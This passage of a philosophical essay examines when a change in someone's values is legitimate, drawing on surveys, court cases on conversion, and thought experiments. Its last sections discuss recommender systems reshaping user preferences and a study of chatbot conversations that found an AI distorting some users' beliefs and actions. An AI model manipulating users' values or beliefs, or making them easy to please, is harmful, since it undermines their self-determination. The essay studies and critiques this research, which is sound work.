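A later survey points towards the first explanation for South Korea. *Trusting Nudges?* (Sunstein, Reisch and Kaiser, 2019) estimated how approval varied between countries after controlling for age, education, trust in institutions and many other factors. South Koreans were about 34 percentage points more likely than comparable Americans to approve of the hidden advertisements, but only about 13 points more likely to approve of government information campaigns. If South Koreans simply liked government policies more, the two gaps might be similar. However, if most Americans already approved of the information campaigns, there was less room for South Korean approval to be higher.

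### Whether the government can be trusted

Some of the variation may come from beliefs about who is doing the persuading. In the same survey, people who trusted public institutions were more likely to approve of the policies. The researchers estimated that an otherwise average person with the lowest possible trust had about a 55 per cent chance of approving of the government encouraging automatic enrolment with a green energy supplier. With the highest possible trust, the chance was almost 95 per cent. For the hidden advertisements, their estimates imply that the chance of approval was about 20 percentage points higher for the most trusting people than for the least trusting.

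Suppose a Hungarian and a South Korean both think a hidden message is acceptable if honest doctors write it for the viewer's own good. If only the South Korean thinks the government would let honest doctors write it, the two will give different verdicts even though they agree on when a hidden message is acceptable. Brandt had this kind of factual difference in mind.

Trust can't explain everything, though. Sunstein, Reisch and Rauber point out that Danes have high trust in their government but approve of these policies less than most other Europeans do. The researchers also suspect that some Chinese participants approved because they were afraid to disapprove, although the survey promised anonymity.

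These surveys are also still about nudges, which needn't change anyone's values, so nobody should infer that Brazilians would excuse Elsa's cult.

### Knobe against Stich and Machery

Philosophers disagree more generally about whether intuitions vary between groups. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, early studies suggested that they do. In 2004, for example, Machery, Mallon, Nichols and Stich argued that East Asians and Westerners tend to have different intuitions about what makes a name refer to a particular person. Haidt argued that people's willingness to condemn harmless acts, such as eating a pet that has died, depends on their socioeconomic status. Results like these are unsettling because nobody chooses where to be born. If growing up in another country would have given me the opposite intuition, I need some reason to think mine is correct.

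Knobe (2019), in *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Robust Across Demographic Differences*, argues that later research shows nearly the opposite. He cites 30 studies in which an unexpected pattern of intuitions found in one group also appeared in others. Knobe (2020), in *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable*, adds that many philosophical questions pull a person towards two opposite answers, and that people in different groups tend to feel both pulls.

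Stich and Machery (2021), in *Demographic Differences in Philosophical Intuition*, call Knobe's account of the research "seriously mistaken" and misleading. According to Downes, in *Philosophical Intuitions and Demographic Differences*, they count 90 studies, with more than 75,000 participants, that report differences between groups. Knobe responds, in Downes's summary, that many of these studies concern personality rather than culture, age or gender. In *Difference and Robustness in the Patterns of Philosophical Intuition Across Demographic Groups*, Knobe adds that even the studies with statistically significant differences show surprising robustness.

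Counting studies won't settle this, because large studies can detect differences that are real but might not matter much. The 90 studies averaged more than 800 participants. If a study splits 800 people equally between two groups, and about half of each group gives a certain answer, a difference of seven percentage points would be statistically significant. If 90 per cent of Germans and 83 per cent of Mexicans condemned what happened to Elsa, Stich and Machery could add the study to their list, but most people in both groups would still agree with Ammann.

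Knobe and his critics can also describe the same data differently. In the cinema surveys, Knobe could point out that the open messages were more popular than the hidden advertisements in all six European countries, while Stich and Machery could point out that 54 per cent of Italians but only 25 per cent of Danes approved of the hidden ones. Ammann's conclusion that the process makes some moral difference requires only the sort of stability that Knobe describes. Her prediction about most people requires more, because a majority can disappear even when the difference runs in the same direction in every country.

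Knobe's 30 studies are a reason to expect that people elsewhere would distinguish between Daniel and Elsa. Researchers would still need to ask them, because intuitions about conversion could vary even if intuitions about names or knowledge are stable.

### Conversion in the courts

Laws against improper conversion are useful evidence because legislators have to say which methods they object to. A Greek law from the 1930s made proselytism a crime. It covered attempts to undermine someone's religious beliefs through inducements or fraud, or by taking advantage of their inexperience, trust, need or naivety. Greek courts convicted Minos Kokkinakis, a Jehovah's Witness, under this law after he visited the wife of an Orthodox cantor and talked to her about religion.

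In *Kokkinakis v. Greece* (1993), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Kokkinakis's conviction violated his freedom of religion. But the judges distinguished bearing Christian witness from improper proselytism, which could include offering material advantages, putting pressure on people in distress, or even using violence or brainwashing. The Greek courts had not shown that Kokkinakis used improper methods. One dissenting judge saw the visit as an experienced specialist in conversion working on a naive woman.

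So Greek legislators, the majority of the judges and this dissenter all thought that a way of changing someone's religion could be improper. They disagreed mainly about how to classify a doorstep conversation.

In 1998, in *Larissis and Others v. Greece*, the same court considered three air force officers who belonged to a Pentecostal church and had tried to convert airmen under their command and civilians. The court accepted their convictions for approaching the airmen but not for approaching the civilians. The officers promoted the same faith to both groups, but the rulings differed because an airman can't easily walk away from his superior. This is close to Ammann's point about being able to stop the process.

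Several Indian states also prohibit conversion by force, fraud or allurement. Odisha (then called Orissa) passed such a law in 1967 and Madhya Pradesh in 1968, and India's Supreme Court upheld both in 1977. These laws use much the same categories as the Greek one, but some apply them in ways that would surprise many Europeans. For example, the law that Uttar Pradesh passed in 2021 counts the offer of free education at a reputable religious school as allurement, though people elsewhere usually consider such an offer charity.

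The same law doesn't count a return to one's immediate previous religion as a conversion. If a Hindu woman becomes a Christian because a church school offers her children free places, her conversion is unlawful, but a Hindu school can lawfully win her back with the same offer. This difference is hard to defend as a judgment about how people are persuaded, and critics say that the authorities use such laws mainly against Christians and Muslims.

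Laws don't directly measure public opinion, and a legislature that wants to protect the majority's religion may cite improper methods because doing so helps justify the law. But this would help only if other people cared about methods. The laws are therefore good evidence that people in both countries are familiar with the distinction, but poor evidence that they apply it regardless of the result.

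### Thought reform as education

The psychiatrist Robert Lifton studied a harder case in *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961). In the 1950s he interviewed Westerners and Chinese people in Hong Kong who had been through the Chinese communists' programme of thought reform in prisons, universities and elsewhere. The programme combined confession with re-education. Participants had to criticise themselves repeatedly in front of a group, while organisers controlled what they could read and hear. Western newspapers called this brainwashing, but the organisers presented it as moral education that helped people correct their mistakes.

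The organisers still seem to have distinguished between good and bad processes. If they had cared only about the result, they would have had no need to call the programme education or to insist that confessions be sincere. They claimed that people ought to change through this sort of process.

The organisers may have known this was false and said it because they expected other people to care. Or they may have believed it and drawn the line differently, thinking a group has every right to press its members until they see the truth. If they were sincere, that would count against the idea that everyone shares Ammann's criterion, but they would still hold that some ways of changing people are better than others.

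### Whether common sense has changed too much

Common sense has changed a great deal over the centuries. An objector can say that the verdict on Elsa therefore reflects only our own time, and that people three hundred years from now may approve of her cult or disapprove of Daniel's concerts.

Surveys provide little evidence about whether verdicts change over time. Sunstein, Reisch and Kaiser compared their results from Denmark, Germany and South Korea with those from their earlier surveys and found that approval was largely stable, even though South Korea had been through a political upheaval. But the surveys were only a few years apart.

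Old books can show whether verdicts have changed over longer periods. In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas argued in the *Summa Theologiae* that nobody should force people who had never been Christians to believe, because believing depends on the will. He also argued that heretics and people who had abandoned the faith should be compelled to keep the promise they had made. Most readers today would accept the first view and find the second appalling. Aquinas evidently thought a conversion could come about in the wrong way, but he drew the line differently from most readers today.

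Eight centuries earlier, Augustine had opposed using force against the Donatists, a rival Christian movement in North Africa. He changed his mind, partly because he saw that fear of the law had brought many of them to what he considered the truth, and that they were now grateful. He still thought the use of force needed justifying, but he justified it by its good result.

Two theologians can't represent everyone's opinions in their time, and they may have been more careful about belief than their neighbours. But their books show that the distinction is older than modern liberalism.

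People have sometimes completely changed their verdict on a particular case. From the nineteenth century to the 1990s, Canada had residential schools that separated Indigenous children from their families and tried to replace their languages and beliefs. Officials described this as education, but in 2008 the Canadian government apologised for it.

How much this should worry us depends on why opinion changed. A new verdict deserves more trust than the old one if people reached it by learning more about the practice, but not if they only followed fashion. Many Canadians changed their minds after former pupils described what had happened to them.

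One objection is that every generation thinks its own changes of opinion were improvements. Pettigrew raised the same problem about a man deciding whether to adopt a child, and here it applies to a whole society. We approve of how common sense has changed because we judge it by today's common sense. Ammann could suggest asking how common sense changed, and whether people could hear the other side and resist. But that would use her standard for processes to defend the opinions that support that standard. The defence has some value, because we would have reason to doubt the standard if the opinions supporting it had formed in ways that failed it, but it would not persuade someone who rejects the standard.

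### Whether self-determination is a local value

Even if people everywhere object to some processes, they may not object for Ammann's reason, which is self-determination. One might expect that reason from someone who lives among people who describe themselves in individual terms.

Three women might all condemn what happened to Elsa, but for different reasons. One might object that Elsa couldn't leave, another that shaping her tastes was a matter for her family and teachers, not the cult, and the third that a person shouldn't take up a new way of life without consulting the people who depend on her. A survey that asked only for a verdict would record complete agreement. But the second woman might approve if Elsa's parents had used a gentler version of the cult's methods, and the third might object to Daniel if he spent several weeks at concerts without telling his wife.

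These differences also appear within countries. Many American parents make a child practise the piano for years and are delighted when she comes to love it, although she was never free to stop. People in the same society may value self-determination for adults and parental guidance for children. Societies may differ mostly in how long the guidance lasts and who is entitled to give it.

If the second and third women were typical of large parts of the world, the claim that some value changes are illegitimate would still have support, because all three women accept it, but Ammann's criterion would lose support. Ammann could answer that the other women are mistaken about what makes Elsa's change wrong. But she relies on widely shared judgments as evidence, so she would need to explain why people's condemnation of Elsa's change counts as evidence while their explanations of what was wrong with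 it do not.

### A study in several societies

A study in perhaps eight or ten societies would settle most of this if its stories varied the process and the result separately, as the refugee stories did. It should also include a process that Ammann's criterion condemns but some societies might accept. For instance, a respected teacher could decide what a young man listens to for two years, with the approval of the young man's family and no way for him to stop.

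Local researchers would have to choose the values. Jazz is a neutral subject in Ohio, but Soviet officials at times condemned it as decadent, and some strict religious communities disapprove of most music. A preliminary survey in each society could identify one value that people admire, one they dislike and one they don't care about.

Translation needs similar care. De Freitas and colleagues had the Spanish and Russian versions of their stories translated back into English to check that the meaning had survived. Back-translation works for descriptions of events but less well for a word like "legitimate", which may have no close equivalent. A plain question about whether there was anything wrong with how the young man came to change would be easier to translate. Participants should also explain their answers in their own words and say whether they think he could have stopped, whether anyone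 deceived him, and whether he was harmed. Without these questions, the researchers couldn't tell whether people who gave different verdicts disagreed about which changes are legitimate or had understood the case differently.

Researchers should compare the differences between stories within each society before comparing average ratings across societies. People in one country may give higher ratings on every scale without caring more about the process.

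Suppose 400 people in each society each read one of four stories, with 100 people per story, and individual ratings on a scale from 0 to 100 have a standard deviation of 25 points. The standard error of the average effect of process is then 25/√100, or 2.5 points, so the margin of error is about 5 points. The margin for the difference between two societies is √2 times larger, or about 7 points. The study could therefore distinguish a society where process changes ratings by 40 points from one where it changes them by 30, but not reliably from one where it changes them by 36. Adding the teacher's story and the neutral value would require more participants.

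Finding suitable participants would be difficult. Sunstein, Reisch and Rauber could not recruit enough people with little education through online surveys in China, Russia, South Africa and South Korea, so they gave more weight to the responses of those they found. De Freitas and colleagues hope that others will test their theory among hunter-gatherers, herders and small-scale farmers, who would have to hear the stories in person. These groups matter because people who fill in online surveys in different countries may have more in common with one another than with their own neighbours.

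Ammann's argument would be weakened most if people in several large societies understood the stories but gave almost the same verdicts on reflection and coercion for every value. If verdicts on reflection and coercion differed greatly everywhere but people disagreed about the teacher, the argument would stand, though the criterion would need more work.

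## Moving from clear cases to unclear ones

Suppose that people everywhere agree about Daniel and Elsa, and that they are right. Then the process by which someone's values change can matter, and we can judge any case that closely resembles one of these two. But few real cases closely resemble either. Finley, whose new love of jazz began with a recommender system, resembles both in some ways. To judge Finley by comparison, we need to know which resemblances matter, and we can't learn that from people's agreement about Daniel and Elsa.

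Ammann tries to distinguish legitimate from illegitimate value change by the criterion of self-determination. The criterion works well for the cases she designed it around, so the four cases below are less clear.

### A child raised in a faith

Miriam's parents take her to church every Sunday, pray with her at bedtime and send her to a church school. By twelve, she cares about doing God's will for its own sake. She never chose any of this, and a six-year-old can't slow, stop or redirect her upbringing. In one respect she had less control than Elsa, who may have chosen her first meetings with the cult. Yet most people would find it absurd to put Miriam's parents in the same category as the cult.

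The boy next door has atheist parents who teach him to care about evidence and fairness, and he had no more say than Miriam did. Somebody has to shape a small child's values, so if we required that the child have a say, every upbringing would fail and we couldn't tell which ones are bad. In *Who's in Charge?*, a study of chatbot conversations, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) say that children appropriately defer to their parents, and that deference does harm only if it leads to a distorted picture of reality, or to judgments and actions that don't fit the person's own values. That test is sensible for an adult, but Miriam at four has few values that her parents' religion could conflict with.

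For children, we could drop the requirement that the person determined the process and ask only whether the adult Miriam can examine her faith and leave it. This would explain why many people who accept religious upbringing still object to parents who forbid a daughter to read about other religions or threaten to disown her if she stops believing.

As with the cult, it also matters why leaving is hard. Fear and ignorance count against Miriam's parents if they deliberately created them, but it doesn't count against them that she would miss the singing or that the church reminds her of her grandmother. An easy exit doesn't clear the parents either, since a girl whose parents bullied her into going may leave at eighteen and never think about it again.

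This revised criterion fits common judgment much better, but it leaves some disputes open. One is whether a state should fund a school that teaches one religion as true and covers all others in a single term. Both sides could agree that pupils should one day be able to leave the faith, but disagree about how much they need to hear about the alternatives before then.

### A new set of colleagues

Owen is a teacher who has never cared much about money. He takes a job at a bank, where his colleagues compare bonuses and watches, and he joins in because he wants them to like him. Keeping up a pretence every day is tiring, and other people often see through it, so it is easiest to start meaning it. Two years later Owen wants to be rich, and not just for what he could buy.

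Changes like this are common. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) point out that behaviour often comes first and the preference develops from it. They also note that other people influence us both by what they do and by what they approve of, and Owen's colleagues influenced him in both ways.

Owen seems similar to Daniel because he chose the job and could resign tomorrow. But Daniel set out to change, while Owen didn't notice that he was changing, so nothing prompted him to stop. Owen determined the process if it is enough that he could have left, but not if he also needed to know what was happening to him.

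Franklin and colleagues report a strict answer from the philosopher Ben Colburn. He objects to subliminal or unconscious ways of changing people's preferences because they prevent a person from correctly understanding why she has the preference. By this standard, Owen's change would be illegitimate, and so would much of what happens to anyone who moves to a new town. Hardly anyone judges ordinary life so harshly. Some people will think Owen has become shallow, but they are objecting to the result of the change.

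A more lenient test is whether the process would have worked if the person had known about it. Suppose a friend had warned Owen on his first day that people at the bank come to care about money. He would probably have come to care about it anyway, because people keep picking up their friends' tastes even when they know they do. But a group that can recruit only by hiding its name and aims fails the test, because it depends on its recruits' ignorance. The test doesn't settle Finley's case, since Finley might or might not have kept watching if a notice had explained why the videos were appearing.

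The test can't replace self-determination, though, and is at best an extra condition, because the drugs might have worked on Elsa whether or not she knew about them.

### An antidepressant

Carla has been depressed for two years. Her doctor offers her an antidepressant and explains the likely effects, and she decides to take it. After a few months she cares about her friends and her garden again, as she had hoped. But she no longer cares about the novel she has been writing since she was twenty. Nobody had told her this might happen. She isn't upset, because she can't see why the novel ever mattered so much.

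The drug didn't give Carla any reasons to care about her friends. Under the parity principle, this is not an objection in itself, and most people would be pleased for her. The change is also acceptable by the standard of self-determination, since she chose the treatment and could come off it with her doctor's help. The effect involving the novel is harder to judge. Carla couldn't keep one effect and refuse the other, and by the time she noticed the second, she no longer wanted to refuse it.

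Two ideas from Franklin and colleagues help separate these changes. A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences, such as the wish to be rid of a racist instinct. A preference-change preference is about how one's preferences form. Carla wanted to care about her friends and was willing to let a drug bring this about, so that change satisfied both kinds of preference. She had no wish to stop caring about the novel. Her doctor didn't manipulate her, but nobody had warned her of this loss, so her consent to the treatment is no evidence that she accepted it.

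But depression can affect meta-preferences too. Suppose Carla had been so ill that she no longer wished to care about anything, and refused the drug. Her doctors treat her against her will, and she thanks them when she recovers. Many people would approve, although Carla had almost no say in the change.

One possible defence of the doctors appeals to what Carla would have wanted with full information, no pressure and plenty of time to think. But Franklin and colleagues observe that choosing those conditions already involves a meta-preference. Some people feel that their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives, and they may not agree that Carla's true preferences are the ones she would have when calm and well informed.

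Carla's thanks alone do not show that her change was legitimate, since Elsa would also thank the cult. To give Carla's thanks more weight than Elsa's, we would have to show that the treatment restored Carla's judgment, without using her agreement with the doctors as proof. A psychiatrist could partly show this by checking whether she can concentrate, weigh options, and change her mind about other things.

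### A pill that makes the next one easier to take

Someone offers Stan a pill that will make him slightly more willing to hurt people for money. He can take up to 100 of these pills, one at a time, and will get a million dollars for each. He knows exactly what they do, and nobody will stop him from refusing the next one.

Stan is a kind man, and at the start he thinks that a slightly callous person does little damage and a very callous one does a great deal. Suppose he considers the harm from taking n pills as bad as losing $15,000 × n². The first pill then adds harm equal to a loss of $15,000, the 33rd adds $975,000, and the 34th adds $1,005,000. He would therefore do best to take 33 pills and stop.

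But each pill also removes a hundredth of his original concern about the harm. After 33 pills he has 67 per cent of that concern left, so he values the harm from the 34th at only about $673,000, and he takes it. He also takes every later pill, because he never values the harm from any of them at more than about $758,000. He ends up with $100 million, having done harm he would originally have valued at $150 million.

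Stan chose every step, with better information than Daniel had about jazz. If self-determination means choosing freely and being able to stop, his change is entirely legitimate. Many people would say he was wicked or foolish to begin, which is a judgment on his choice, and Ammann can agree with it. But by the 34th pill, something also seems to have gone wrong with his control over what he is becoming. He can still refuse the pill just by saying no, but he has lost the motive to do so.

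A cult that left its doors unlocked but removed its members' wish to leave could make the same defence. If Elsa's case is bad because she can't change course, then being able to stop must include being able to want to stop. Stan's later changes are then suspect too, even though he entered into them freely.

Before taking the first pill, Stan might foresee this and sign a contract that forbids him to take the 34th. When he reaches the 34th, he will want to break the contract, and someone will have to enforce it. It is unclear whether stopping or continuing would then be self-determined, because Stan's earlier and later selves want different things and the criterion doesn't determine which of them counts.

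Perhaps the earlier Stan should decide, since the pills haven't yet affected him. A series of changes would then be legitimate only if the person would accept at the outset where it is likely to lead. This is much too strict as a general rule, though it would be good advice for a town councillor whom a builder has just invited to a free dinner. It would let a teenage radical reject becoming a moderate by fifty, as she probably will, even if decades of experience and argument would be what changed her mind.

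The obvious fix is to limit the veto to changes that don't come about through learning. This rule handles the radical and Stan well, because the radical learns something on the way to becoming a moderate and Stan learns nothing from his pills. But it would also let Carla, who is severely depressed, veto the treatment she is later grateful for. Anyone who thinks her doctors were right would need to add an exception for people whose judgment is already impaired, and say who decides when it is.

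### The argument that influence is everywhere

A sceptic might say that these difficulties were predictable, because parents, friends, schools and advertisers influence everybody's values and nobody can escape such influence. Franklin and colleagues call the contexts in which people behave "omnipresent". The sceptic concludes that it is arbitrary to single out Elsa's change, since there is no uninfluenced change to compare it with.

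The conclusion doesn't follow, because Ammann's distinction is between ways of influencing people and doesn't require any change to be free of influence. Daniel's friend influenced him just by loving jazz. Some ways of influencing people can be illegitimate even if everyone influences others in some way.

Acceptable changes can shade gradually into unacceptable ones and still leave clear cases at both ends. The sceptic could object by imagining a hundred versions of Daniel's story, in which his friend presses him a little harder each time until, in the last version, she is running Elsa's cult. If no single step turns an acceptable change into an unacceptable one, the last version seems as acceptable as the first. But the same reasoning would prove that midnight is as bright as noon, since no single second turns day into night.

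A practical objection, which is harder to answer, is that the distinction may be real but not much use if it is clear only in cases where everybody already agrees. The law already forbids drugging people against their will and locking them up, so nobody needs a theory of value change to act against a cult that does these things. People would want the theory for faith schools, advertising and recommender systems, where its implications are least clear.

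Ammann allows that legitimacy may come in degrees, so she could reply that the distinction can rank cases even if it can't say where the line falls. Here is how the seven people do on three parts of self-determination:

| Person | Chose to start | Knew how it might change them | Could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel | Yes | Roughly | Yes |
| Carla, who agreed to treatment | Yes | In part | Yes |
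| Owen | Chose the job, not the change | No | Yes, if he had noticed |
| Finley | No | No | Yes, with some difficulty |
| Stan | Yes | Yes | Yes, but he stopped wanting to |
| Miriam | No | No | Not for many years |
| Elsa | Perhaps | No | No |

If one person does at least as well as another in every column, and better in at least one, we can rank them without deciding how much each column matters. Daniel ranks above Carla, and Carla above Owen. But we can't rank Finley above Elsa this way, because Elsa may have chosen to start and Finley didn't. Most people would say what happened to Finley was much milder, so they must be giving more weight to the last column, or to something the table leaves out, such as the drugs.

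Rankings are more useful for comparing two versions of one case. Miriam's parents can see that letting her read about other religions takes her further from Elsa's position, even if they don't know exactly where the line is. A platform that lets Finley switch off recommendations is better than the same platform without that option. But a court deciding whether the platform had broken a law would need a line, and somebody would have to draw it partly by convention, as countries do with the age of consent.

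### Recommender systems and assistants

AI researchers have had to face cases like Finley's directly. Franklin and colleagues describe how a commercial recommender system can change what its users like. The system suggests items based on a user's past behaviour, her behaviour shapes her preferences, and her new preferences shape what she does next. This can become a runaway loop, even if the platform is only trying to get more clicks.

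They distinguish preference change in general from permissible preference change and from outright manipulation. This is close to Ammann's distinction, but they define a preference as any mental process, conscious or not, that produces a sense of liking or disliking. That includes many passing tastes that nobody would call values.

Franklin and colleagues collect several proposals for where to draw the line, which lead to different conclusions about Finley. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an influence manipulative if it doesn't engage people's capacity for reflective choice. Finley could reflect on the videos, so they don't clearly count as manipulative by this test. The economist Richard Thaler objects to "sludge", meaning techniques that serve the designer's interests at the expense of the person's own, and Finley's recommendations mainly served the company. The draft of the European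 Union's AI Act that Franklin and colleagues quote prohibited subliminal techniques that distort a person's behaviour in a way that causes physical or psychological harm. Finley has apparently suffered neither kind of harm.

Franklin and colleagues leave the choice among these proposals open. They argue for a new field, "preference science", to work out when changing someone's preferences is ethical and when it should be legal.

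The same problem affects AI alignment, the project of getting AI systems to act according to human values. Much of this work aims to satisfy people's preferences. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object that it is unclear what alignment with a person means once her preferences change. An assistant that always served its user's original preferences would have to discourage Daniel from learning to like jazz. If it served whatever preferences its user ended up with, it could succeed by making the user easy to please. To avoid both outcomes, its designers would need to say which changes it may help bring about.

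Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should instead follow standards suited to their social roles, such as the role of a good assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate these standards. An advantage is that nobody has to settle the general theory of legitimate value change first. But the negotiators would still have to decide how a good assistant may influence its user's values, and they would probably disagree about the same cases that divide everyone else.

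### Looking for distorted values in 1.5 million conversations

Sharma and colleagues wrote criteria specific enough for a language model to apply, and used them to examine 1,499,397 conversations people had with Claude in one week of December 2025. Claude is a chatbot made by Anthropic, where two of the four researchers work.

Anthropic measured "value judgment distortion potential", the extent to which a user hands her moral judgments over to the chatbot, on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe. A user who regularly asks whether she is a good person might count as moderate, and one who says she trusts only the chatbot's ethical guidance would count as severe. The rating doesn't require that her values have changed or that she regrets anything. Anthropic reports severe potential in roughly 1 in 2,100 conversations.

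"Actualized" value judgment distortion means that the chatbot has actually shifted the user's values in a way she doesn't endorse or that conflicts with her authentic values. The classifier requires clear evidence that the user took on a value or moral stance from the conversation and later expressed regret, discomfort or disavowal because of the chatbot's influence. If the evidence is unclear, the answer is "unknown".

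The instructions contrast this with "legitimate value development". Signs include the user arguing back before reaching a view, feeling clarity or relief, and describing the view as their own decision. The classifier should also ignore cases where a user's values shifted because the chatbot corrected a factual mistake.

Sharma and colleagues found no actualized value distortion in the 1.5 million conversations. They did find actualized distortion of users' beliefs about reality in about 720 conversations (0.048 per cent) and of users' actions in about 270 (0.018 per cent).

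If the classifier caught every case, finding none in 1.5 million would imply, with 95 per cent confidence, that the true rate was below about 1 in 500,000. If it caught only one case in a hundred, the limit would be about 1 in 5,000. The limit therefore depends heavily on how well the classifier works, which the researchers had little chance to find out.

They did test the measures of potential and of related factors, such as how vulnerable the user was. One person rated 50 conversations on seven scales, giving 350 ratings. The model they used, Claude Opus 4.5, matched these ratings exactly 74 per cent of the time and was within one level 96 per cent of the time. The second figure is less impressive than it sounds, because on a four-level scale a rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level of everything except "severe".

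The researchers checked the classifiers for actualized distortion of beliefs and actions against a handful of real examples, but they could find no real examples for values. They do report that in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with actualized value distortion got unusually low ratings. This implies that the classifier flagged some conversations in that set, but the researchers don't say how many or whether the flags were correct.

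### Why regret is the wrong test

Even a classifier that applied these criteria perfectly would miss Elsa's case. She thinks her love of jazz is warranted, so she has nothing to regret. If she told a friend that the cult had brought her clarity and relief, she would show one of the listed signs of legitimate development. The criteria can detect an influence that has worn off or never fully took hold, but not one that a user has come to endorse.

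Sharma and colleagues recognise much of this. They say that detecting no cases isn't evidence that there were none, that people can lose themselves for years without noticing, and that a user with regrets may never return to tell the chatbot. Because they examined each conversation separately, they would also have missed anyone who complained in a new one.

Their results for beliefs suggest that requiring regret can miss many cases. The researchers counted a user's beliefs as distorted if she came to believe something false and clearly said so, whether or not she regretted it. Most of the users in this group still held the belief, so requiring regret would have excluded most of the cases.

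They didn't need to consider regret for the belief because they could ask whether it was false. A value can't be checked against the facts in the same way, and calling it bad would mean judging the result. They therefore relied on the user's own later judgment, which respects her authority over her values, but the conversation may already have changed her by then.

Regret can also make a legitimate change look illegitimate. Suppose a woman spends an evening arguing with a chatbot about farming and decides that she cares about animals too much to eat them. Her family teases her for a week until she gives in and tells the chatbot that it talked her into something she never believed. The classifier might well record a distortion, although most of the pressure came from her family.

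User satisfaction is no better a guide. Among the conversations that users rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received positive ratings more often than average.

A better study would examine the process directly. Sharma and colleagues recommend interviews, randomised trials, and studies that follow users across many conversations. Researchers could ask people beforehand what they care about and how they would be willing to change, then check whether the chatbot offered alternatives, concealed an aim or discouraged them from consulting anyone else. They could then judge a change without waiting to see whether the user regrets it.

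They would still have to decide what to say about the users who worry Sharma and colleagues most, those who handed over their moral judgments to a chatbot. Almost all of these users had asked for its verdicts. Nobody pressed them to ask, and they could close the window at any time, so by the standard of self-determination they look much like Daniel. But if each verdict makes a user a little less inclined to make the next judgment herself, she may be closer to Stan.
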